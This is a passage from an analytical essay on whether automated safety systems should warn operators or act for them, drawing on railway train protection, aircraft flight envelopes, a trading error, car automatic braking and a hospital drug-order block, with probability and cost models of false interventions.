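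Slowing down earlier would probably have prevented the collision. The automatic brakes came on 2,822 feet before the point where the train should have stopped, and the train was still moving at about 36 mph when it got there. If it was going 75 mph when braking began, it slowed by an average of about 1.1 mph per second. At the same rate, a train going 59 mph would have needed about 2,300 feet to brake and would have stopped at the platform.

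The operator had the means to do this, since the cab had an emergency brake button and a manual mode. The obstacle was the ban and what staff thought would happen if they broke it. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included management's failure to let controllers and supervisors use their own experience and judgement. The NTSB wrote in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the metro, that controllers were responsible for daily operations but had neither the authority nor the procedures to carry out that responsibility.

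Manual driving had also hidden a flaw in the automatic system. The signalling left enough room for a train to stop safely only if it could slow by at least 1.65 mph per second. On very slippery rails, the specification for the wheel-slide control equipment allowed trains to slow by as little as 0.88 mph per second. For most or all of the metro's history, operators had unknowingly made up the difference by driving more cautiously in bad weather.

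Warning signs appeared soon after the ban. Trains overran platforms 14 times in the 17 days before it and 85 times in December. The ban also failed to reduce the number of flat wheels, which rose from 82 in the six weeks before it to 92 in the six weeks after. Other causes may have contributed to both increases, but managers did not examine either. Before managers remove operators' power to take over, they need to find out what operators have been using it for.

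The Shady Grove collision is a poor argument for letting operators switch to manual whenever they like. The NTSB accepted that people had caused most of Metrorail's earlier accidents and incidents. After the collision, the metro required operators to take control in a specific situation. If a train's permitted speed rose above 49 mph in bad weather, the controller had to tell the operator to stop the train and then drive it manually to the next station. *W 0414 W 0415 Improper Vehicle Movement events* (2026), from WMSC, the commission that oversees Metrorail's safety, quotes a similar current rule, under which trains normally run automatically with passengers on board, but a controller or a written order can authorise an exception.

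### Cancelling within limits

ETCS, the European signalling system, builds conditions of this kind into the equipment on the train. It gives each train a "movement authority", permission to travel as far as a particular point. If the train passes that point without further permission, the emergency brake comes on. But a failed track circuit or a broken radio link can leave a train with no movement authority even though the line ahead is clear, and someone must then be able to send it forward.

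The driver does this with a function officially called "Override". The standard includes default limits, which each country can change:

1. The driver obtains the signaller's authorisation to pass the end of the movement authority.
2. The driver selects the function, which is available only when the train is at or below a set speed. The default is zero, so the train has to be standing still.
3. For the next 60 seconds or 200 metres, whichever ends first, the train may pass the point without triggering the emergency brake. ETCS holds it to 30 km/h during this time.
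4. The train continues in a mode called "staff responsible", with a default ceiling of 40 km/h. The driver has to watch for obstructions, and normal supervision returns when the train receives a new movement authority.

Under the default settings, ETCS follows the Commission's 1922 rule that a train must stop before it proceeds, and adds a speed limit afterwards. The limit helps because a driver can use the function by mistake. ETCS cannot check whether the signaller gave permission, and neither can TPWS when a driver resets it and carries on. But a train at 30 km/h can stop in about 60 metres with ordinary braking, which British engineers assumed to be 6%g for TPWS. A driver who has misunderstood the signaller therefore has a reasonable chance of seeing an obstruction and stopping, or of hitting it slowly.

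Drivers could cancel an Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn without any such limits. The driver at Ladbroke Grove cancelled the last horn at nearly 40 mph, and the equipment then allowed the train to accelerate to 50 mph.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft and cars

An aircraft cannot stop before its pilot takes over, so its designers have to decide whether the pilot can exceed a limit in flight. Airbus and Boeing have made different choices.

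Airbus aircraft from the A320 onwards use hard protection. Their flight computers normally prevent the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees, putting more than 2.5g of load on the aircraft, or raising the nose so far that the wings stall. The pilot can pull the sidestick all the way back, but the aircraft will go only as far as the limit. The Boeing 777 uses soft protection. If it banks beyond about 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank by applying more force.

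Airbus's approach helps most when there is no time to be careful. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground can pull back fully and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can manage, without having to feel for the point at which it would stall. Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The pilots recovered control with a manoeuvre that put about 5g on the aircraft, twice its design limit, and landed it damaged. A hard limit of 2.5g might have made that recovery impossible. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the roll in the first place, so the case does not clearly favour either approach.

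Hard protection is most dangerous when the machine has the wrong information. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 near Bilbao. The computers treated the two matching readings as correct and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it, and they had to keep pulling back on the stick. The pilots could not cancel the intervention with the ordinary controls. To regain normal handling, they had to work out how to switch off some of the units that supplied the false data, which also removed the protection. At low altitude, they might not have had time to do this.

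Accident statistics are unlikely to show which philosophy is safer, because fatal accidents are rare in both companies' modern aircraft and the aircraft differ in many other ways. Experiments with car drivers provide some evidence on the narrower question of how people react to the two kinds of protection.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) reports driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai that tested two situations. In one, the vehicle ahead slowed sharply and the driver had not braked. In the other, the driver was about to change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. The experimenters compared warning the driver with having the machine act directly, by braking in the first situation and blocking the steering in the second. In both, the warning was less effective at preventing accidents because drivers sometimes disregarded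 it.

Drivers readily accepted a machine that braked for them but were less willing to accept one that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist when it stops them from doing something they want to do. For lane changes, they suggest soft protection in the form of a stiffer steering wheel.

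The machine in these experiments never made a mistake, so the drivers' reluctance cannot have come from experiencing false interventions. They would probably object more to a real machine, which would sometimes block a safe lane change. This matters to designers because drivers who dislike a system may switch it off. But the drivers' preference should carry less weight when other people bear much of the risk. For example, passengers have good reason to want their train stopped at a red signal even if the driver dislikes it.

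Soft protection also prevents fewer accidents when the danger is real, because it works only if the driver gives up the dangerous action. The next section gives the probabilities behind this trade-off. Soft protection assumes that an operator who meets resistance will think again, but that assumption failed badly in a 2022 trading error.

### Citi's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. This created an order worth $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

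The order system had both soft and hard blocks. It displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, and the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without reading the whole list. Hard blocks on individual shares removed $248 billion of the order. A second window then displayed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

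Another screen had helped mislead the trader. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the order multiplied the number of units by minus one instead of by the index price. It displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended sale. The soft block on the total value also lacked data, and displayed only a message that the system could not find the value. The trader had just seen the expected number and now faced hundreds of warnings, which are easy to dismiss when a person is already confident the order is right.

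Later automatic controls suspended many of the remaining orders, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. Several European share indices fell sharply during the selling, and the bank lost $48 million. Two teams that were supposed to monitor trading did not alert the trader in time. The trader noticed that the bank's positions looked wrong, found the mistake and cancelled the order. Taking away the trader's power to act would have been a poor remedy, because the trader who dismissed the warnings also stopped the damage.

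Citi's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest British financial firms, records in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 alerts were for hard blocks, but none of those blocks applied to the order as a whole. Citi's equivalent desk in New York had used such a block since 2013. The two regulators fined the London firm about £61.6 million in total.

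Eleven days after the error, the firm added a hard block at $4 billion. That limit is about 70 times the value of the intended sale, so it would not have blocked the trade the trader meant to make. The mistaken order was 111 times the limit. When an operator's worst mistakes are this far outside normal work, a designer can block them with no option to cancel, and still let the operator cancel interventions in less extreme cases, where the operator may well be right and the machine wrong. Train protection systems cannot rely on such a gap, because a train that passes a red signal by mistake may be moving no faster than one that has permission to pass it.

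## How can one work out whether a machine should warn or act?

A warning prevents an accident only if the operator heeds it. An automatic action doesn't depend on the operator, but it usually does more harm than a warning when the machine is wrong. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how often the machine is right, how often operators heed its warnings, how common the danger is, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Inagaki and Sheridan built a probability model from the first two of these factors, in the same paper that reports the simulator experiments on braking and lane changes.

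### The model

At any moment the situation is either safe or unsafe, and the driver is either acting or not. The machine estimates both and can get either wrong. In the braking case, it first checks whether the vehicle ahead has slowed sharply and then whether the driver is braking. It steps in if it detects danger but no braking. In the lane-change case, it first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes and then checks whether a faster vehicle is coming up behind.

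Five probabilities describe how well this works:

- *d*: the machine recognises an unsafe situation as unsafe.
- *f*: the machine takes a safe situation for an unsafe one.
- *r*: the machine reads the driver correctly, as not braking in the first case or as changing lanes in the second.
- *h*: a driver who receives a warning heeds it.
- *g*: a driver who meets soft protection gives way to it.

| | Driver fails to brake | Driver starts an unsafe lane change |
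|---|---|---|
| Accident prevented by a warning | d × r × h | d × r × h |
| Accident prevented by soft protection | (not modelled) | d × r × g |
| Accident prevented by automatic braking or hard protection | d × r | d × r |
| Wrong support, when the situation is safe | f × r | f × r |

Acting always prevents at least as many accidents as warning, because the formula for a warning is the same except for the extra factor *h*, which cannot be more than one. Hard protection prevents at least as many as soft protection for the same reason. Soft protection prevents more accidents than a warning if drivers give way to a stiff steering wheel more readily than they heed an alarm, but the formulas do not show whether they do.

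This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, automatic actions always work, and the machine makes the same errors whether it warns or acts. Every type of support is therefore equally likely to be wrong, but the consequences differ. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a false warning is annoying, while sudden braking on a clear road may get the car hit from behind. A warning is more intrusive, however, when the machine wrongly expects a lane change that the driver never meant to make. The driver may not notice that the machine has blocked it, but a false alarm is hard to miss.

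The formulas describe these consequences but not how much each one matters or how often danger arises. They also leave out how drivers respond to soft protection when the machine is wrong. Soft protection is most useful if drivers give way to it when the danger is real and override it when it isn't. If they give way equally often in both cases, it works like hard protection that fails at random.

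### Adding costs and base rates

*Expected value* is the usual way to include the missing quantities. The analyst multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the lower total. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies this method to the choice between a person and a machine for detecting failures. The comparison requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the losses and benefits from their decisions, and the probability of a failure, often called the base rate.

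Suppose trains make a million approaches to signals, and in 100 of them there is danger and the driver has not responded. The machine catches 99% of these and misfires on 0.1% of the rest. If it acts, it makes 99 true interventions and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its interventions are warranted. The percentage is this low because approaches that need no intervention are so much more common.

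If the machine only warns, and drivers heed 80% of its warnings, it prevents about 79 accidents, compared with 99 if it acts. Acting therefore prevents about 20 more accidents, but it replaces 1,000 false warnings with 1,000 false actions. It is the better choice only if an accident does more than about 50 times as much harm as a false action adds over a false warning. If one false action in 50 caused an equally bad accident, acting would have no advantage.

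The next table varies these assumptions. Acting is better than warning when an accident costs more than the extra cost of a false action multiplied by the number in the last column.

| Dangerous approaches per million | Misfire rate | Warnings heeded | Interventions warranted | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 80% | 9% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 50% | 5 |
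| 100 | 0.01% | 80% | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 80% | 1% | 500 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95% | 9% | 200 |

Making danger ten times rarer has about the same effect as making the machine misfire ten times as often. Improving detection from 99% to 100% hardly changes the ratio. The share of warnings that operators heed matters a lot, and it may not stay at 80% if most warnings are false.

The example also treats every dangerous approach as an accident, when most would end harmlessly. Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013) report in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains* that trains on four large American railroads ran past the limit of their authority 820 times in about a billion train-miles in 2007 and 2008. Of those violations, 12 led to accidents, or about 1.5%. At that rate, the break-even ratio in the example rises from 50 to about 3,500.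 If an accident did harm equivalent to one death, at the British value of £1.8 million, acting would be worthwhile only if a false stop cost less than about £520 more than a false warning. A stop that delayed several trains might well cost more than that.

A designer can improve these odds without a better sensor by limiting where the machine may act. Stow, Zhao and Harrison found that about 3.3% of signal approaches in seven British signalling areas were to red signals. TPWS loops switch on only when the signal is red, so they cannot stop a train on the other 96.7% of approaches. If the machine in the example had the same restriction, it would have about 33,000 chances to misfire instead of a million. It would make about 33 false interventions and the same 99 true ones, so 75% would be warranted. The acceptable extra cost of a false stop would rise from £520 to about £16,000. Stow, Zhao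 and Harrison also found that the share of red approaches varies widely between signals, so the advantage would differ from place to place.

### Waiting for better evidence

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that one simple way to reduce false interventions is to let the machine decide as late as possible. By then it has more information, and an attentive driver has had more time to respond. But a warning has to come earlier than an intervention by the machine, because a person needs time to understand the warning and react.

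Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so automatic braking can start as late as 25 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm, the car covers another 30 metres before braking, so the warning must come at 55 metres. During those 1.5 seconds many drivers will brake without help, and the vehicle ahead may move off. An automatic system can hold off braking to see whether either happens, but a warning delayed until 25 metres would come too late for the driver to stop.

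The model's assumption of equal error rates therefore understates the case for automatic action, which can misfire less often than a warning even with the same sensors. A system can also combine the two by warning early and acting late. In the original example, about 20 dangerous approaches remain after drivers heed the warnings. If waiting lets the machine discard nine-tenths of its false alarms, it makes about 100 false interventions to deal with those 20, and the break-even ratio falls from 50 to 5.

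This method is less useful for trains because they take so long to stop. An automatic brake on a freight train may have to come on a mile or more before the stopping point, when the driver may have a good plan to brake a little later.

### The 99.5% target for American trains

The positive train control computer on an American train repeatedly predicts where the train would stop if the brakes came on now. The prediction is inexact because the condition of the brakes, the weight of the cars and other details vary. Designers therefore add a safety margin to the predicted stopping distance, and the computer applies the brakes when the total reaches the point the train must not pass.

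Setting the size of the margin means trading one error against the other. Dasher, Anaya and Morrison (2023), in *I-ETMS™ Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement*, explain that designers of one widely used system aim for 99.5% of passenger trains to stop before the target. A margin large enough for trains with poor brakes makes trains with good brakes stop well short. It can also make the computer intervene when a competent driver still has the train under control.

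An earlier PTC programme had aimed for 99.9995%, but Brosseau and colleagues could find no statistical justification for that figure. When they simulated freight trains using an algorithm from that programme, 75% stopped much too early, meaning more than 500 feet short from speeds below 30 mph or more than 1,200 feet short from higher speeds.

To choose a new target, they estimated how often several failures would happen together. According to the railroads' records, drivers missed signals and passed the limit of their authority about once in every million train-miles. The team assumed that a driver who had missed the signals would also miss the PTC display 40% of the time and the audible warning 20% of the time. They multiplied these figures by the chance that the automatic brake would fail to stop the train in time, and by 1.5%, the share of violations that lead to an accident.

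| Trains that stop before the target | Estimated time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Without PTC | 2 months |
| 95% | 42 years |
| 99.5% | 417 years |
| 99.95% | 4,167 years |
| 99.9995% | 416,667 years |

These estimates cover only accidents that follow authority violations on the four railroads. Moving from 95% to 99.5% would prevent about one such accident every 47 years. Moving from 99.5% to 99.9995% would prevent one every 417 years, but would make many more trains stop too early. Brosseau and colleagues recommended 99.5%, which seems reasonable on these figures, although they did not estimate the cost of the early stops.

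Better information can reduce one type of error without increasing the other as much. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement* (2022) compares a basic test algorithm with improved versions on the same simulated passenger trains.

| Version | Stopped before the target | Stopped much too early |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97.90% | 21.21% |
| Learns from the train's earlier braking | 99.13% | 26.90% |
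| Adjusts for the number of locomotives and cars | 99.68% | 37.79% |
| Uses settings for each operator's fleet | 99.96% | 30.16% |

All three improvements stopped more trains in time but also stopped more too early. The settings for each fleet did better on both measures than the adjustment for locomotives and cars, but the comparison is rough because the researchers measured the fleet settings against a slightly different baseline.

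Another version of the system waits longer before intervening. When a train is within 1,000 feet of its target and moving at no more than 10 mph, the computer ignores the usual braking curve and intervenes only when the train needs its emergency brake to stop in time. In the simulations, at least 99.99% of trains stopped before the target, and only about 0.1% stopped more than 100 feet short. At least at these low speeds, a stronger brake gives the driver more time to act before the machine has to intervene.

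### Blocking drunk drivers

Detecting drunk drivers is a harder case, because the machine has to assess the driver on every trip. In 2021 the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the agency had not yet issued the rule, partly because detection near the legal alcohol limit still made too many errors.

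NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one in every 1,800 of the about 227 billion driving trips Americans make a year. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a survey. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, 1.5% of adults surveyed said they had driven after drinking too much in the past 30 days.

Suppose every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers. The detectors would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips each year, but they would also wrongly stop about 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of their interventions would be warranted. NHTSA writes that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That estimate is too low for a fully equipped fleet. It might fit the first few years of a rule, when only new cars would have the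 equipment, but the agency does not explain the figure.

A detector that blocks alcohol-impaired drivers with 99.9% accuracy might still be worthwhile, because the stakes are high. NHTSA values the deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2023 at about $165 billion. If the detector prevented all of them, the benefit would be about $730 for each sober trip it wrongly stopped. This figure leaves out the value of preventing injuries, but it assumes that blocked drivers do not find another car. At 99% accuracy, the benefit would fall to about $70 per wrongly stopped trip, which is less than many people would lose by missing a day's work. NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close to 99.9%.

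A warning would probably be a weak alternative to blocking a drunk driver, who has already decided to drive and may be in no state to reconsider. But the best response also depends on when the machine detects the problem. Keeping a parked car from moving is usually safe, but NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. The same evidence may therefore justify blocking the driver before the trip and a gentler response once the car is on the road.

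### When errors happen together

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply *d* by *r* because they assume that the machine's two checks fail independently. The assumption matters most when a false intervention requires both checks to fail. Suppose a driver does not intend to change lanes and the next lane is clear. The machine will intervene only if it misreads both the driver and the traffic. If each check is wrong 1% of the time and they fail independently, this happens once in 10,000 such cases, but if the same fault always affects both checks, it happens once in 100.

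The machine's errors may also coincide with the operator's. Fog or low sun can hide a danger from a driver and a camera at the same time. A machine that catches 99% of all dangers in testing may catch a smaller share of the ones the driver has missed, which are the ones that matter. If it caught only 60% of those in the original example, acting would prevent 12 more accidents than warning would, down from 20, and the break-even ratio would rise from 50 to about 83.

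The freight estimates are less sensitive to this problem than they look. A driver who is asleep will miss the signals, the display and the audible warning. If every driver who missed a signal also missed the display and the warning, only the automatic brake would help, and the estimated time between accidents would fall from 417 years to about 33, which is still 200 times better than having no PTC.

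Braking failures can also cluster in particular trains. In simulations by Dasher and colleagues, the basic algorithm stopped 97.9% of trains before the target. Most of the overruns came from two of the 39 combinations of locomotives and cars. If each combination was tested about equally often, those two overran at least a fifth of the time, and passengers on those trains would have had far less protection than the average suggests.

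## What do false interventions do to safety?

False interventions have three main causes. Sometimes faulty equipment reacts to a danger that does not exist. Sometimes the equipment works as designed, but the rule it follows does not fit the case. And sometimes the machine responds to a danger that would be real if the operator were not already dealing with it. Engineers can reduce the first kind with better equipment, the second with more exact rules, and the third by making the machine wait longer before it acts.

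A false intervention can injure people or cause delay. Operators can also lose trust in the machine and may then find ways to bypass it.

### Faults on American railroads

The Pennsylvania Railroad put an early train control system into regular service on its 54-mile Lewistown branch in July 1923. Its signal engineer testified that in the nine months to March 1924 there were very few "false clear" failures, in which the equipment shows a line as clear when it is not. But there were 368 other failures, about four every three days. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* does not report how many of these stopped a train. Many were repeated failures of the same parts, and the railroad made 25 changes to the device as it gained experience.

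Modern equipment also stops trains unnecessarily. *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often PTC does this, using records from four unnamed railroads. The average was 182.7 unnecessary stops per million train-miles, or about one every 5,500 miles, and the railroads ranged from 126 to 464.

The industry's older goal was no more than one false brake application per million train-miles. The new measure is broader because it also counts trains that had to stop for other reasons, such as a trackside unit losing communication, but the gap between the goal and the measured rate is large even allowing for that. Onboard software caused the most stops, and the study's projections imply that onboard hardware caused about a fifth.

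These figures are rough because they come from a model based on help-desk tickets from 2018 to 2020, when railroads were still completing PTC and its reliability was improving. At one railroad, staff could not identify the cause of more than 30% of events in early 2020. British engineers have had similar trouble. The Train Protection Strategy Group counted about 15,000 fault records for trackside TPWS equipment between 2009 and 2014, and testing confirmed no fault in 24% of them.

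PTC caused little delay on average. Vieira and colleagues estimated that all PTC problems together reduced average train speed by 0.20%. At the average freight speed of 24.6 mph, that adds about 27 minutes over 5,500 miles. This total also includes delays from other causes, such as crews making mistakes with the system, so the average unnecessary stop delayed a train by less than half an hour.

A fault can also leave a train unprotected. Crews usually cannot repair failed hardware on the way, so the study assumes they isolate PTC and run without it to their destination or a repair point. PTC was active 99.79% of the time, so trains ran unprotected for about one hour in every 480.

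### Buffer stops and train timers

British engineers have dealt with two kinds of false TPWS intervention at buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a terminal track. In one, distortion of the field around the loops made some trains brake unnecessarily, so engineers replaced the loops with smaller "mini-loops".

Many of the other unnecessary brake applications probably duplicated what the driver was already doing, because drivers normally slow down as they approach a buffer stop. In 2007 Network Rail began adjusting the equipment at 660 sites so that a train could be 50 metres from the buffers with its speedometer reading 10 mph without triggering the brakes. A train at that speed needs about 17 metres to stop with ordinary braking at 6%g, so an attentive driver has plenty of room. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, the change greatly reduced brake applications and kept most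 of the safety benefit.

The group later rejected a change that would have made TPWS stricter by lengthening the timers on trains that brake at less than 12%g. The loops would then have tripped these trains at lower speeds, as they already do with freight trains. For a train that brakes at 9%g, the usual setting on the fastest lines would have fallen from 46 mph to about 40 mph.

The group expected drivers of these trains to trigger the brakes more often, especially at first. It feared that they would "lose faith in the system" and become more likely to reset the equipment and carry on without permission. It also saw practical problems, because drivers would have needed a different driving style for each type of train and someone would have had to make sure that every train had the right timer.

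The safety gain at signals would also have been limited. A train going much too fast trips the distant loops with either timer, and whether it can then stop in time depends on where the loops are, not on the timer. With 200 metres of clear track beyond the signal, TPWS would still have protected a train braking at 9%g only up to about 65 mph. The decision therefore looks reasonable, although the group had no measurement of how much faith drivers would lose.

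### How false alarms and misses affect trust

Experiments with warnings suggest that the loss of trust depends partly on whether operators can see what caused the alarm. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator. During a 27-minute drive, each driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car adjusting its position, and five that needed a response. A quarter of the drivers had no alarm, and the rest had one of three versions of it.

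| When the alarm sounded | Share of alarms that were accurate | Drivers' trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at dangerous events | 100% | 3.3 |
| Also at harmless events | 29% | 3.8 |
| Also at random | 29% | 2.5 |

Unnecessary alarms did not reduce trust when drivers could see the reason for them. Drivers braked at 82% of the alarms for harmless events but at only 35% of the random ones. In real danger, drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more, while those who had heard understandable alarms braked more often. But the type of alarm made no measurable difference in the last and most sudden event.

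Drivers in the experiment heard 12 unneeded alarms in about 16 miles, far more than they would hear on the road. A road trial that Lees and Lee cite recorded one false alarm about every 220 miles. Understandable alarms also had a drawback, because drivers who received them braked more often at harmless events.

The results suggest that a random fault damages trust more than a duplicate warning or a rule whose purpose the operator can see. But drivers could ignore these warnings. A train driver cannot ignore a hard brake application, so any loss of trust has to show in what the driver does next, such as resetting the equipment too soon or asking to isolate it.

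Researchers separate two parts of an operator's trust in alarms. Compliance is the willingness to respond when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the willingness to assume that all is well when it does not. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested how false alarms and misses affect each in 2007, with 32 students who did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, though one would expect them to reduce only compliance. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, and they did less harm to overall performance than false alarms.

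An operator who expects a system to miss some dangers can compensate by watching more carefully. After many false alarms, though, the operator may doubt the system both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't. This is a reason to be wary of setting a machine to intervene at the slightest sign of danger.

### Injuries in the air and on the road

False interventions can also injure people directly. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later it dropped another 400. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many of the injured had been standing or not wearing their seat belts.

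The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the sequence of events:

1. One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false readings, or spikes, for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.
2. The flight control computers had a filter for such errors. When they detected a spike, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used an earlier value.
3. If another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as genuine.
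4. The false reading indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, so the computers pushed the nose down.

The investigators never found out what first set off the false readings. They knew of no other case like it in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The failure was too rare to show that the protection did more harm than good overall, but it illustrates why the effect of a single false intervention matters as much as how often they happen. A false PTC stop usually delays a train by minutes, while the fault on Flight 72 threw people against the cabin ceiling.

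On the road, false braking mainly endangers the vehicle behind. Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. In October 2025 America's road-safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation into about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose systems may brake for obstacles that are not there. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. One report mentions a death, although the document's total for deaths is zero.

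Daimler told NHTSA that the great majority of these events were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. But the agency found that a different make of braking system on the same truck models had a significantly lower rate of complaints. This suggests that some of the false braking was avoidable, unless the other system also missed more real dangers, which the complaints can't show.

Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because their camera software could brake earlier than drivers expected. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) that it had "conservatively tuned" the software. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. The remedy was to retune the software to match drivers' expectations more closely. Network Rail made a similar change at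 buffer stops.

About 7% of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with 1% of the Hyundai reports. The true crash risk per false braking is probably lower in both cases, because people are more likely to report a false braking if it leads to a crash. This risk matters because, in the previous section's example, one equally bad accident for every 50 false actions was enough to cancel the advantage of acting over warning.

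An American standard will require automatic braking at up to 90 mph. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from 2029 to 2031, mainly because current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks for data on false braking and its risks. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 100 metres to stop from 90 mph, four times as far as from 45 mph, so the system must identify an obstacle correctly from much farther away.

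### A block on drug orders

A hospital trial in Philadelphia tested an intervention aimed at the combination of the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which is dangerous because taking them together makes bleeding more likely. Brian Strom, one of the researchers, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few" drug interactions shown to matter. The intervention was very effective but sometimes did not fit the patient.

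Between August 2006 and February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hospitals' standard practice or to an almost complete block. Blocked clinicians could still get the order through, but usually had to call the pharmacy. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

The block succeeded in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 14% of 148 under standard practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately: two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin.

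The software worked as its designers intended. The drug interaction was a real danger, but the rule did not account for the danger of going without the drug. If clinicians who faced the block would otherwise have acted like those under standard practice, the block changed about 85 additional orders, or 21 for each of the four harmful delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many serious bleeds those changes prevented, but the trial measured orders, not bleeding. Stopping the trial was a sensible precaution because the delays were known harms and the benefit was still an estimate.

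A faster way to cancel the block might have kept much of the benefit. A clinician could, for instance, confirm that the patient needed the drug urgently and have a pharmacist review the order afterwards. But clinicians might begin confirming this by habit, as train drivers came to press the AWS button.

### Why the F-16 waits

Designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the American F-16 fighter made false interventions a central concern. They ranked avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, below doing no harm and, second, not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that interrupted these manoeuvres would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would probably switch it off.

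The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at about 5g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and takes control only when the path would barely clear the ground. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would normally have pulled up, so the system rarely duplicates the pilot's work. The pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre.

The US Air Force began using the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. Such a rescue is stronger evidence than a count of TPWS brake applications, because most trains that pass a red signal would not have hit anything, while a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot almost certainly would have hit the ground.

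The design works because the F-16 can change direction very quickly. A freight train takes a long distance to stop, so its computer must intervene much earlier.

### Is a false stop a cheap price for safety?

Delaying a train needlessly is better than risking a collision when stopping is safe, the delay is small, and staff leave the protection switched on. This is a poor defence of false interventions in an aircraft, on a busy road, or in a hospital, where the intervention itself can put people in danger. Automatic braking can also be unsafe on railways, as the American railroads argued in the 1920s about long freight trains.

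False interventions can also be a serious problem when nobody gets hurt. At the rate Vieira and colleagues estimated, PTC would stop trains unnecessarily about 183,000 times in a billion train-miles. Before PTC, four large railroads had 12 accidents caused by trains running past the limits of their authority over about that distance. That is about 15,000 unnecessary stops for each such accident PTC could prevent.

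If each accident did harm equivalent to one death, at the British value of £1.8 million, the stops would be worthwhile only if they cost less than about £120 each. If each were as deadly as the Chatsworth collision, which killed 25 people, the limit would be about £3,000. A typical stop may well cost something between these figures, so the stops are not clearly worthwhile. This comparison somewhat understates the case for PTC, which also prevents derailments caused by speeding and protects track workers, and which has probably become more reliable since 2020.

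The larger risk is that false interventions lead people to switch the protection off. In the previous section's example, a machine that acted prevented 99 accidents per million signal approaches, while one that only warned prevented about 79. If staff switched off the first machine on a fifth of journeys, it too would prevent only about 79. The American railroads were far from that point, with PTC active 99.79% of the time, but the law required them to keep it on.

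## What happens when operators misread the machine?

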